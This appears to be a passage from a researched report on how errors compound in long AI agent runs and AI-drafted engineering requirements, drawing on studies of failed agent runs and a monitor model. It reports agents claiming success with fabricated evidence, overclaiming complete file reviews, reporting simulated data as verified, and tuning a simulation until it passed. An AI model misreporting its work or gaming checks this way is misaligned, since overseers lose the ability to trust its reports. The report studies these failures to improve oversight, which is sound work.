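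By that rule, *State v. Smith* should not have been in the tracker, which listed generative AI as the system involved although the entry correctly recorded the lawyer's denial. Newsroom America points out that an exact quotation shows only that the words are in the source, and the category attached to them can still be wrong. One misfiled case changes a total of 48 by about 2%, but we cannot tell from this one error how many of the other 47 entries have the same fault.

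The 48 incidents also don't measure how many false citations people have filed. A false citation in a brief reaches such a list only if somebody notices it, a judge writes about it, and the compilers find the decision. Axis's rules also require the decision to establish that AI was responsible. If a lawyer finds an invented case and deletes it before filing, there is no public record of it.

### What the caught cases leave out

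The number of known cases is the number of errors multiplied by the share that are caught and reported. A list of 48 cases could come from 60 errors with 80% caught and reported, or from 4,800 errors with 1% caught and reported. If the list doubles in a year, people may be making twice as many errors or checking twice as often.

The times to detection have a similar bias. Eight and 22 days are short, but both documents had expert or hostile readers from the start. A false source in a 2025 report that goes unnoticed until 2030 will not appear in any list until then. The defect table of a newly delivered engineering project understates the number of defects for the same reason.

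False citations are probably overrepresented as well, because they are easy to prove. Burton Crawford could say at once that she had not written the books attributed to her. The error in the battery store's requirements is harder to detect because 40 °C is an ordinary number in an internal document, and someone would need a reason to check it against weather records.

None of these cases shows an AI-written assumption travelling from a requirements document into a built system. The health department's notices came closest, but the judge stepped in before anyone received money to run a project under them. The lack of an example is weak evidence that this does not happen, because companies keep most requirements private and an engineer who finds a bad one can correct it without telling the public. Even after a visible failure, investigators would need a record of who or what wrote the requirement.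 In Nebraska, the court had the brief and the lawyer's own account, but the origin of two citations remained unresolved.

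## Estimating how errors add up over many steps

Outsiders cannot calculate an error rate from the published cases because they do not know how many sound documents the same people and tools produced. Someone planning a long AI run instead has to measure how often a single step goes wrong, then calculate the effect over a hundred steps in a row.

### If nobody repairs anything

Suppose each step is right with probability p, regardless of the steps before it, and nobody repairs an error. A run of n steps succeeds only if all of them are right, so its chance of success is p^n. To find the length at which that chance has dropped to s, set p^n equal to s and solve for n:

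n = ln(s) ÷ ln(p)

| Accuracy per step (p) | Success over 100 steps | Length at 50% success | Length at 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.6% | 14 steps | 2 steps |
| 0.99 | 37% | 69 steps | 10 steps |
| 0.999 | 90% | 693 steps | 105 steps |

Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.9 percentage points on a test of single steps, but it makes the achievable run ten times as long. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula to argue that short tests therefore understate progress.

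The formula often appears as an illustration, without measurements to support it. *Less Is More* (Narasimhan, 2026), for example, calculates that four tool calls that are each 90% reliable give 66% success. The paper's own agents did much worse when answering questions about program code through a series of tool calls. The best, an older open model, got 25% right. The same model got 58% when it only filled in a fixed form and an ordinary program built the query from it. Giving the model fewer chances to go wrong probably helped, although the form also made its job easier.

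### Adding repair

Agents fix many of their own mistakes. In the coding runs covered in the next section, 71% of the successful ones had recovered from an error. To include this, let e be the probability that a step errs and u the share of errors that become irreversible, meaning that nobody repairs them before lock-in. The chance of success is then

(1 − e × u)^n

If each step has a 5% chance of introducing an error (e = 0.05) and each error has a 10% chance of going unrepaired (u = 0.1), a run of 100 steps contains five errors on average but succeeds 61% of the time. Without repair, it would succeed 0.6% of the time.

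The formula contains e and u only as a product, so halving the error rate (e) with a better model or halving the irreversible share (u) with better checks would have the same effect, raising success from 61% to 78%. An agent that errs in only 2% of steps but never repairs its errors would complete a 100-step job just 13% of the time. It would still score better than the agent with 61% success on any test that counts errors per step.

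But if each of the five errors takes four extra steps to fix, the run grows to about 120 steps and the success rate drops to 55%. The share of errors that can't be reversed can also rise during a project, because a draft is easier to change than a cooler that has already been ordered.

### Errors that lead to more errors

Both formulas hold only if the error rate stays the same throughout a run. Sinha and colleagues tested whether it does with a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. They gave a model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

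A turn counted as correct if the model updated the total correctly, even if the total was already wrong. This separates new errors from inherited ones. For example, if the model had 50 when the right total was 40, and correctly added 7 to get 57, the turn counted as correct.

Nearly all the models in the main test got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best one made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, a model would complete 68 turns without a mistake more than half the time.

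To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with an invented history and chose what share of it was wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even when the whole history was correct, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. They attribute it to models being trained to continue text in the most likely way, so that they tend to follow errors with more errors. Length did almost no harm to very large models, but they still made more errors when the history contained errors.

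Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, did not show the effect. The Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were as accurate at turn 100 after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues suggest two possible causes: training that rewards correct results, and the removal of earlier reasoning from the model's input. Reasoning also let models do far more in one turn. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% success, which by the formula means about one error in 9,750 additions. DeepSeek-V3, without written reasoning, could add no more than six.

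This is encouraging only with respect to new errors. A reasoning model that receives a false value of 40 °C can calculate perfectly from it, and Sinha and colleagues would score that step as correct. They also read failed runs from three more realistic agent benchmarks and estimated that 20% to 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning, but judging individual steps in those runs is subjective.

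### A test of the formula on nine models

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) tested the formula on 10,664 runs by nine models. In three of the four kinds of task, the models followed a series of instructions to keep account balances, track a variable or edit a string of characters. In the fourth, an agent had to follow a hidden chain by inspecting one link at a time, so it could not plan ahead.

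Mittal fitted three curves to each of the 36 combinations of model and task: p^n, a straight line, and a curve that stays high up to a certain length and then drops. p^n fitted best in 28 of them. The best of three curves can still fit poorly, and the results for the chain task show a problem. The last row of the table below shows the p^n curve that matches GPT-4o-mini at eight steps.

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
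|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| Constant accuracy of 0.818 | 67% | 45% | 20% | 4% |

The error rate per step was not constant. A constant accuracy low enough to explain the result at eight steps would have caused many failures at four. Mittal also found that accuracy per step, averaged over long runs, fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last. Testing these models only up to four steps would have given no warning of the result at eight.

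The paper's projection for longer tasks contains a mistake or an unexplained step. Mittal takes an average accuracy per step of 0.61 and reports that the formula gives a success rate of 0.42 at eight steps and 0.24 at a hundred. But 0.61^8 is 0.02, and 0.61^100 is nearly zero. Mittal may have calculated a separate curve for each model and task, then averaged the curves. Suppose half of all tasks have an accuracy of 0.99 per step and the other half 0.5. The average accuracy is 0.745, and 0.745^8 is 0.09, but the actual success rate over eight steps is 0.46, because nearly all the easy tasks succeed. Applying the formula to the average accuracy can therefore greatly underestimate the success rate.

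Mittal tested old models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, on synthetic tasks, so the percentages are a poor guide to current agents. One result is still relevant to shortening an agent's history as a way to keep errors out of it. In Mittal's runs, success fell faster as tasks got longer when the agent saw only a shortened history, whereas Sinha and colleagues found that shortening the history improved accuracy. The tasks probably explain the difference. An agent keeping a running total needs only the latest total, but one tracking several balances can lose information it needs when its history is shortened.

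### Teams of agents

An agent working alone can pass an error only to its own later steps, but an agent in a team can also pass it to other agents. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, structure and benchmark, giving each the same computing budget. They report an "error amplification" for each structure. The last column below is a simpler measure, calculated from their average success rates.

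| Structure | Success | Reported amplification | Failure rate relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent agents, outputs joined without comparison | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Agents debating with each other | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Coordinator who checks the others' work | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Coordinator plus direct messages between agents | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 |

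Kim and colleagues' figure of 17.2 estimates the extra work caused by failed coordination, based on the text the agents produced. It does not mean that independent agents fail 17 times as often. A single agent already failed 53% of the time, so even a team that always failed would reach only 1.9 times that rate. Kim and colleagues put the ratio of failure rates at about 1.1 to 1.3. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) quotes the 17.2 figure beside a proof that n independent agents can raise the probability of failure at most n-fold. That proof also rules out a 17-fold increase here, because Kim and colleagues tried no more than nine agents. In their statistical analysis, the amplification figure had no significant effect of its own on success once they accounted for the other measures of coordination.

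The results support having someone compare the agents' outputs, because the independent teams did worst on average. But on average, teams with a coordinator only matched one agent's success rate, and they used nearly four times as much text. The type of task mattered far more. Teams with a coordinator did 81% better than one agent on financial analysis, where agents can research separate questions in parallel, and 50% worse on a planning game in which each move depends on the one before. An engineering pipeline is closer to the planning game, because each document builds on the last. The models were from the GPT-5 generation or earlier, so newer ones may coordinate better.

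### How long a task current models can finish

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR's fitted curve gives the model a 50% chance of success. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026 was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warned that its tasks at the time could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

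*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update published on 20 November, uses longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. METR (2026) had estimated a doubling time of seven months for 2019 to 2025. The trend is more certain than the task lengths. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), every variation of the analysis changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human completion times could make the task lengths too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

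A single constant error rate does not fit these measurements. If it did, all tasks of the same length would be about equally hard for a given model. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its 50% horizon and always failed on another third. METR runs each task six times, so if every run had an even chance of success, only about 3% of tasks would give the same result every time, rather than about two thirds.

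Success rates also do not fall steadily as tasks get longer. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly changed between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. If the error rate per minute were constant, a model that succeeded on 95% of 2-minute tasks would succeed on 46% of 30-minute tasks.

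Models also have more trouble with work that does not come from a benchmark. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on real tasks set by its employees than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's longer-established tasks are self-contained and a program can check the answers, while work inside a company depends on things nobody has written down. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates that at 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's internal data. His estimate depends on converting scores from other benchmarks into METR's hours.

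Writing requirements is more like open-ended research than a coding task that a program can grade, because someone has to judge which assumptions are safe. METR's November update included open-ended research tasks. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by the models useful, though newer models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" it within a year. A long time horizon in software is therefore weak evidence that a model will write sound requirements.

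The horizons also cannot show whether models make fewer errors or repair more of them. METR scores only the final result, so an agent that makes ten mistakes and fixes them all gets the same score as one that makes none. In the repair formula, halving either the error rate or the share of errors that are irreversible roughly doubles the length at which half the runs succeed.

### Estimating the rates for your own pipeline

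Published error rates come from other models and other tasks, so a team needs to measure its own. It should first define a step, such as one tool call or one finished artifact, and use that definition throughout. It then needs a sample of completed runs whose results have been checked against a source outside the pipeline. For each error in those runs, a reviewer records the step where it entered and whether it was fixed before delivery.

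Suppose a team reviews 50 runs of 40 steps each, 2,000 steps in all, and finds 60 errors, 12 of them unrepaired. The error rate e is 60 ÷ 2,000, or 3%, and the irreversible share u is 12 ÷ 60, or 20%. The formula predicts that (1 − 0.03 × 0.2)^40, or 79%, of the runs will succeed, so about 11 of the 50 should fail. If only five failed, the 12 unrepaired errors must have clustered in a few runs. The team should find out what those five runs had in common before it makes calculations for longer runs. It should also estimate the rates separately for each type of task, because of the averaging problem in Mittal's projection.

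The team can check whether the rate is constant by comparing success at different run lengths. If 80% of 20-step runs succeed, a constant rate would give 64% at 40 steps and 41% at 80. A much lower figure at 80 steps suggests that errors become more common or harder to repair as runs get longer, and the team should not use the formula to predict results at 160 steps.

Difficult runs have more errors throughout, so comparing error rates before and after the first mistake in a run is less informative than it seems. In a better test, adapted from Sinha and colleagues, the team repeatedly gives the same stage two versions of an earlier artifact, one correct and one with a deliberate error. Reviewers count how often the deliberate error ends up in the output, which measures inheritance, and how many unrelated new errors appear, which shows whether seeing an error makes the model more likely to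 make others.

Small samples can make a pipeline look safer than it is. If n independent trials produce no failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ n, at 95% confidence. So 300 steps without an irreversible error are compatible with an error rate of 1% per step. At that rate, only 37% of 100-step runs would succeed. Steps in the same run are rarely independent, so counting whole runs is safer, but 30 clean runs still allow a failure rate of nearly 10% per run. Any unrepaired error that reviewers miss, such as a mistake in the requirements they check the work against, makes the predicted number of failures too low.

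## Reading agent runs to see when errors start and when they show

To estimate error rates for its own pipeline, a team has to read complete runs and decide where each error entered and whether the agent fixed it. Reading the runs can also show how long an error stayed repairable, whether anything in the run contradicted it, and what the agent did about it. Between them, Zhao and colleagues and Wang and colleagues annotated more than 1,200 failed runs this way.

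### How to annotate a failed run

The reviewer first compares the final result with the task to find what failed, then works back to the step that introduced the error and reads forward from there. The table shows the findings for an invented run in which an agent plans the cooling for the battery store.

| Step | What happened | Annotation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The agent reads a climate table for the wrong town and notes a site maximum of 40 °C | Origin |
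| 11 | A web page it opens for another purpose mentions a 47 °C afternoon at the site | Contradicting evidence, never mentioned |
| 18 | The agent orders the cooler and never returns to the temperature | Lock-in |
| 22 | A simulation with local weather data reports cells above 55 °C | First visible sign |
| 23 | The agent lowers the charging rate in the simulation until it passes | Response, which leaves the 40 °C in place |

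Evidence that contradicts an error is easy to confuse with a visible sign of the error. The web page at step 11 reveals the error only if someone compares it with the agent's notes, whereas the simulation at step 22 is a visible sign because it reports a problem directly.

The origin is usually the hardest entry to fill in. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives rules for the common difficulties. An error that the agent later repaired does not count. If one agent gives another a wrong instruction and the second carries it out, the origin is the instruction. A checker who overlooks an error has not introduced it. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also judges each step by what the agent knew at the time. By that rule, if the right official table contains a wrong figure, an agent that copies the figure has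 made no mistake, and the error began in the table.

*TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes a diagnostic tool that accepts an error only if it can quote both the wrong statement and what it contradicts. This rule excludes vague accusations, but it would also exclude an invented temperature of 40 °C that nothing in the run contradicts. To find that kind of error, a reviewer needs a source from outside the run, such as weather records.

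Wang and colleagues record whether an agent acted on contradicting evidence, acknowledged it but carried on, had it in its input without mentioning it, or never saw it. If the agent responded, the reviewer should also check whether the wrong statement is still in the plan afterwards. At step 23, the agent changed its next action but left the 40 °C value in the plan.

Annotation is slow, and people often disagree. Zhang and colleagues' annotators typically needed 30 to 40 minutes per run. When two of them marked the same run, they chose the same origin 40% of the time, and in 38% of pairs their choices were more than 20 steps apart. Zhao and colleagues report much better agreement on the timing, with a weighted kappa of at least 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. But their failed runs were shorter, with a median of 27 steps compared with 145 in Zhang and colleagues'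 runs, and a weighted kappa gives credit for near misses. Both of their annotators also started from the same draft by Claude Opus 4.6, which probably made their answers more similar. A team should have two people annotate at least some runs without a draft, and record a range of steps when they can't agree.

### Timing in 1,184 failed coding runs

Zhao and colleagues started with 3,843 runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks in which automatic tests grade the final state of the computer. They kept 1,794 runs on 89 tasks; 610 of these runs succeeded and 1,184 failed. The runs cover seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, in each of three scaffolds, the programs that give a model its tools and return the results. Pass rates ranged from 19% to 45% across the combinations of model and scaffold.

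For each failed run, the annotators marked the decisive error, the one that determined the failure. Half of the failed runs had made this error by step 7, and in half, failure was locked in by about step 12. Among the runs that showed a visible sign at all, the sign appeared at a median of about step 16.

These medians seem to leave five steps for recovery between error and lock-in, yet the median recovery window was one step. Both figures can be right, because the difference between two medians is generally not the median of the differences. Five invented runs show how this happens:

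| Run | Decisive error | Lock-in | Recovery window |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 12 | 7 |
| C | 7 | 9 | 2 |
| D | 12 | 13 | 1 |
| E | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Median | 7 | 12 | 1 |

The median error comes from run C and the median lock-in from run B, so subtracting one from the other describes neither run.

In the real data, 39% of decisive errors left no step for recovery, 44% left three or more, and 239 runs stayed recoverable for more than ten steps. Even a perfect check after every step could therefore have caught only about 61% of the failures in time. Zhao and colleagues' estimate of around ten steps before a visible sign also needs caution, because it compares medians of 7 and 16, and the second median excludes runs that never showed a sign.

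### A change of directory that failed silently

In the website run from the first section, the delay was 21 steps. At step 2 the agent searched for the hidden folder that marks a Git repository and told the computer to move to wherever that folder was. A successful change of directory prints nothing, so the agent took the lack of output as success. But the command also prints nothing if the search finds no such folder, because it then "moves" to the current directory, which is valid but has no effect.

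At step 6 the agent checked the current Git branch and tried to create a new one, again getting no output. It then wrote page after page in the wrong directory. Because a web page can be saved in almost any directory, no error appeared until step 23, when the agent tried to add its work to Git.

Git normally prints an error when someone runs these commands outside a repository, so it is odd that none appears at step 6. If the software recording the terminal missed an error there, the first visible sign came at the moment of lock-in, 17 steps earlier than the recording shows. In either case, printing the current directory after step 2 would have exposed the mistake with one extra step.

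### False premises and other causes

The website run failed because of a false premise, which Zhao and colleagues define as an unverified assumption about the task or the environment. False premises were the most common cause of the decisive errors.

| Cause of the decisive error | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| False premise | 30.7% |
| Missing knowledge of the subject or a tool | 24.0% |
| Ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement | 14.9% |
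| Sound strategy, badly carried out | 8.8% |
| Obstacle in the environment | 8.8% |
| Misreading output or an error message | 4.4% |
| Continuing despite contrary evidence | 4.1% |
| Acting before a basic check | 3.7% |
| Other | 0.6% |

In 58% of the failures, by their count, the agent could have avoided the error with information it already had. In one run, an agent had to create a shared folder. It joined two commands so that the second would run only if the first succeeded. The first was to create the folder, and only the second used `sudo`, a program for running commands as an administrator. The agent got the message that `sudo` was not found, concluded that it lacked permission, and eventually built the folder somewhere else. But the message showed that the second command had run, which meant the first had already created the folder in the right place.

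Such misuse of available information was the largest group of causes in all 21 combinations of model and scaffold, with shares from 44% to 80%. The mix of causes may change as tasks get longer. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks step by step in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* and found that planning errors and memory failures, such as forgetting a constraint, came to dominate.

### How successful runs recovered

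Of the successful runs, 71% recovered from at least one error. Successful and failed runs received error signals about equally often, in 74% and 72% of cases. But 92% of successful runs responded to at least one signal, compared with 37% of failed runs before lock-in.

Part of that gap comes from the counting method. A successful run never locks in, so a response at any step counts. In a failed run, only a response before lock-in counts, and many of the signals probably came after lock-in. The 37% is therefore a poor measure of how often agents ignore warnings they could still act on.

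Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, and failed attempts took 12. A team could use its own figures to set a step limit, after which an agent must recheck its diagnosis before trying another repair. But harder problems also take longer to fix, so a limit would not necessarily make more attempts succeed.

### What agents did after lock-in

Only 18% of the failed runs ended soon after lock-in. Zhao and colleagues sorted them all by what the agent mainly did in the remaining steps:

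| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks that cannot change the result | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Repairs to the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Giving up | 18% | 4% | 2 |
| Repeating the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Claiming success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |

In 26% of all failures, the agent claimed to have finished and backed the claim with made-up evidence, though this fabricated success was not always the main behaviour in the run. In 84% of these cases the fabrication began at or after lock-in, so it was usually a consequence of the failure. It can still start a new error in a larger pipeline, because the next stage may accept the false report as a finished result.

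Newer models also misreport their work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Tara Research Team, 2026) tested twelve models, including eight proprietary frontier models run in their makers' own command-line tools. In 68% of runs, agents failed to read every file they were asked to review. In 80% of those runs, they either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read everything. The team compared each agent's final message with the record of files it had opened. Other teams could easily automate this check.

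### Catching a failure during the run

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether a second model could catch failures as they happened. They showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 only the opening part of a run and asked whether the run had already locked in. The test used 2,659 such openings from 300 failed and 300 successful runs.

Given only the task's name, the monitor caught 18.2% of the cases that had locked in. Adding the task's main requirements raised this recall to 28.8%. Recall rose from 3% to 22% for errors in which the agent had ignored a requirement, and from 15% to 32% for false premises. It rose only from 38% to 42% for obstacles in the environment, which were already easier to recognise from the agent's behaviour.

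The monitor's alarms were right 82% of the time, but it flagged fewer than 9% of failures before lock-in, so it mostly confirmed failures that were already beyond repair. In the battery store, showing a monitor the requirements would not help if they contained the false 40 °C, because it would probably approve the undersized cooler for the same reason the test engineer did.

### Contradicting evidence that nobody used

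Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed runs by teams of agents, mostly on research questions. They took 88 of the runs from Who&When, a public benchmark for finding the agent and step responsible for a failure. The failure originated a median of 18% of the way through the run, or about step 9 of a 50-step run. The final failure came a median of 67% of the run later.

In 68 runs (72%), evidence contradicting the error appeared in the record before the failure. In 32 of these, the evidence was already there when the error entered. Agents acted on the evidence in only seven of the 68 runs and left it unused in 88%. In 41 runs they had it in their input and never mentioned it, and in 19 they acknowledged it and continued unchanged. In one of those 19, a checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

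A problem was flagged in 29 runs, and in 34 an agent responded in some way, usually by making a new plan or trying again. No response fully removed the false belief or faulty plan that the agents were working from, although four removed part of it. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem, so the same loop returned in another form.

These results describe only failed runs. If an agent had used the evidence to correct its belief, the run might have succeeded and been left out of the sample. The 88% is therefore not the rate at which agents ignore evidence in general, and responses may sometimes work even though none did in these runs. Zhao and colleagues' successful runs show that agents often recover.

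Fabrication was the origin in 26% of the 95 runs. An agent invented a fact or a search result, or gave a tool a placeholder such as a nonexistent file path, and later steps relied on it. This is a different problem from fabricated success in the coding runs, which also accounted for 26%.

### Which controls might have reached the errors

For each run, Wang and colleagues listed the controls that could have observed the error and acted on it, and chose the most direct one.

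| Control | Runs it could have reached | Runs where it was the most direct |
|---|---|---|
| Independent judge reading the unused evidence | 70 (74%) | 11 |
| Goals, limits and required evidence fixed before the start | 64 (67%) | 17 |
| Re-checking beliefs against the environment | 41 (43%) | 17 |
| Rule for stopping stalled runs | 38 (40%) | 14 |
| Recording the source of every stored fact | 36 (38%) | 20 |
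| Human review | 31 (33%) | 0 |
| Rules that block forbidden actions | 30 (32%) | 3 |
| Tests | 20 (21%) | 8 |
| Rules for coordination between agents | 18 (19%) | 4 |
| Keeping untrusted data apart from instructions | 4 (4%) | 1 |
| Saved copies of the agent's state | 1 (1%) | 0 |

These are judgments made after reading the runs, and nobody reran the agents with any of the controls in place. An independent judge could have read the unused evidence in 70 runs, but it might have overlooked it as the agents did. The table is a reasonable list of what to try first, but the percentages should not be used to calculate how many failures a control would prevent.

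Recording sources was the most direct control more often than any other, because it works well against fabrications. A rule against storing claims without a source would have rejected many of them, but not the 40 °C figure in the invented run, which came from a source about the wrong town.

In a separate question, Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's state to before the error's origin would have been enough in 35 runs, although saved copies appear almost useless in the table. The results probably differ because a saved copy cannot detect an error, so something else has to trigger the restoration. In 56 runs the error was in the plan, the task brief or a stopping rule, and a restored agent would have repeated it.

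In another run they describe, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find a repository. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Resetting the agent's memory would not have been enough, because the account would have kept its new name.

### How far the two studies agree

Both studies found that errors typically start in about the first quarter of a run, and that agents often had the information they needed. In Zhao and colleagues' study, people checked and finalised every label. In Wang and colleagues' study, separate instances of Claude assigned the labels, and no person has yet checked a sample drawn from the full set.

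Who&When already contained human labels for the decisive step, which allows a partial check of the AI's labels. The AI placed the origin of the error within one step of the human label in 59% of the 88 runs. It placed the origin earlier than the human did in 37 runs, usually because the error was already in the plan, and later in 11. A review of all 11 later cases showed that in most of them the agents had repaired the error the human had marked.

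Some of the Who&When failures also had a cause outside the agents. A text search of the benchmark's 58 hand-built runs found 26 in which the model provider's content filter had stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of them, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The benchmark lists an agent other than the coordinator as the cause of 21 of those failures.

The agents in both studies are now old, and they worked in sandboxes, closed test environments where mistakes do no outside harm. No run in Wang and colleagues' sample changed a shared or outside system. Neither study includes a real engineering project, where an error may pass through several organisations over months and people may question it at each hand-over.

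### Evidence from newer studies

Rahman and colleagues did the closest large replication. Their annotators marked first mistakes in a set of 2,518 runs. Of the runs with such a mistake, 69.5% never solved the task, and in 38.5% the agent never noticed the mistake. In 84% of failed coding and computer-use runs, the last step looked correct. The replication is not fully independent because both teams took runs from the same public collection, which supplied 71% of Zhao and colleagues' data. Rahman and colleagues call their recovery results directional because they come from smaller samples.

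The comparison between types of task helps in deciding where to add tests. After a first mistake, software-engineering agents still solved the task 72% of the time, although in 76% of cases they did not notice the mistake by reasoning alone. Failing tests and error messages exposed what they had missed. Agents doing general computer tasks noticed their mistakes more often but recovered in only 19% of runs, because they had less feedback to guide a repair. Drafting requirements is probably closer to these general tasks, since a false site temperature produces no error message.

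Errors can start late in a run. Qi and colleagues found that the critical error often came in the middle or later part of customer-service and large coding runs, where agents gathered information before making decisions. In about a third of the 685 travel-planning runs in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, the error started in the last 17 steps. Similarly, an agent that reads for an hour before writing a requirement may make its worst mistake late in its run, even though this is still early in the engineering project.

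Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured when runs went wrong rather than judging it. They rebuilt the computer's state at different points in a failed coding run, restarted the agent many times from each point, and counted how often it succeeded. In one run, 9 of 32 restarts succeeded from just before the agent searched for the wrong part of a program, and 0 of 32 succeeded from just after. Across 47 failed runs by the main agent, the largest drop in the chance of success came at a median of 28% of the way through, usually while the agent was still reading and hadn't changed any code. The point of no return, where they were 95% confident that the chance of success was below 15%, came a median of six steps later.

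These results support the finding that errors often start early, but they weaken the idea that a reviewer can reliably identify the cause. Four AI judges had marked the first mistake in the same runs, but for 66% of their labels, the agent's chance of success did not fall at the marked step. A human annotator did little better, with no drop for five of the ten labels tested. In 30 of the 47 runs, the chance of success fell gradually over several steps, so no single step was decisive. Shen and colleagues did not test the labels from the two earlier studies, which may be better, but those labels also come from reading a run after it failed.

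Knowing the right point to restart was valuable. Real restarts from the beginning succeeded 39% of the time, while continuing from the chosen points would have succeeded an estimated 26% of the time. Both agents used small open Qwen models, so the timing may differ for the strongest current models. The method also needed about 331 restarts per failed run, a computer state that the researchers could rebuild exactly, and an automatic test of the result, which a team checking a requirements document rarely has.

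## Catching AI-made assumptions as they enter requirements

A requirements document rarely comes with an automatic test, so people have to find its false statements by reading, preferably before anyone uses them in calculations. Readers will find it hard to spot where a model has filled a gap in the brief without saying so, and AI drafting also gives them fewer chances to ask about such gaps. Onagh and Nayebi point out that a model can go from a description to a working program in one step, without the intermediate stages at which people used to clarify what was missing.

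### Four ways a wrong statement gets in

| Kind of entry | Example from the battery store | How to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | The draft cites a site survey that nobody carried out | Ask to see the survey |
| Guessed value | The brief gives no maximum air temperature, and the model writes 40 °C | Ask where the number comes from |
| Dropped condition | The brief requires the cells to stay below 55 °C with one fan broken, and the draft leaves out the fan | Look for each condition of the brief in the draft |
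| Misread source | The model takes an average July maximum of 40 °C for the highest temperature on record | Open the source and check what the number measures |

No single check finds all four. Checking the draft line by line will not reveal the missing fan, and a guess with a citation attached looks the same as a misread source until someone opens the cited source.

### How often it happens

In *On the Viability of Requirements Generation From Code*, Korn, Bartel and colleagues (2026) had a model write requirements from the code of two existing programs. People trained in requirements work then judged whether the code did what each requirement described. Seven of the 114 requirements (6.1%) described something the code did not do. The rate was 1.8% (1 of 56) for a well-maintained messaging program and 10.3% (6 of 58) for a student project. Cleaner code may explain the difference, but seven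 cases are too few to tell. Code is an unusually complete source, so a model drafting from a half-page brief probably invents requirements more often.

The model was poor at recognising which requirements lacked support. When the researchers asked it for requirements with no clear evidence in the code, it produced 41, but the reviewers found most of them in the code. The paper's introduction gives this share as 73.8%, which appears to be the recall figure from a later table. The tables imply 38 of 41, or 93%. The model saw only part of the code at a time, which may explain some of the mistakes.

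In *Benchmarking and Studying the LLM-based Agent System in End-to-End Software Development*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2025) had agents build 50 Python projects from written requirements. The best setup met 53.5% of the requirements. In a sample of 1,000 unmet requirements, the agents had completely overlooked 27.9% and misread or oversimplified 22.2%. Since about half of all requirements went unmet, the agents overlooked very roughly one in seven of all requirements and misread or oversimplified about one in nine.

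When a designer agent first wrote a plan for the developer agent, the share of requirements met fell from 53.5% to 32.8% with the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The developer agent still had the original requirements, but Zeng and colleagues suspect that it followed the plan and copied its mistakes.

*E2EDev* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem in 360 generated web projects that experts examined. Requirements lost detail as one agent rewrote them for the next. In one system, the product manager agent repeatedly compressed requirements it was instructed to restate. Systems that put the original wording back into later prompts lost fewer details.

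Dropped constraints are especially hard to notice from the result. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran agents 20,160 times on 48 tasks. The instructions were either complete or had one kind of information missing or ambiguous. The table shows the results for missing information.

| Missing from the instructions | Finished the task | Obeyed the constraints | Did both |
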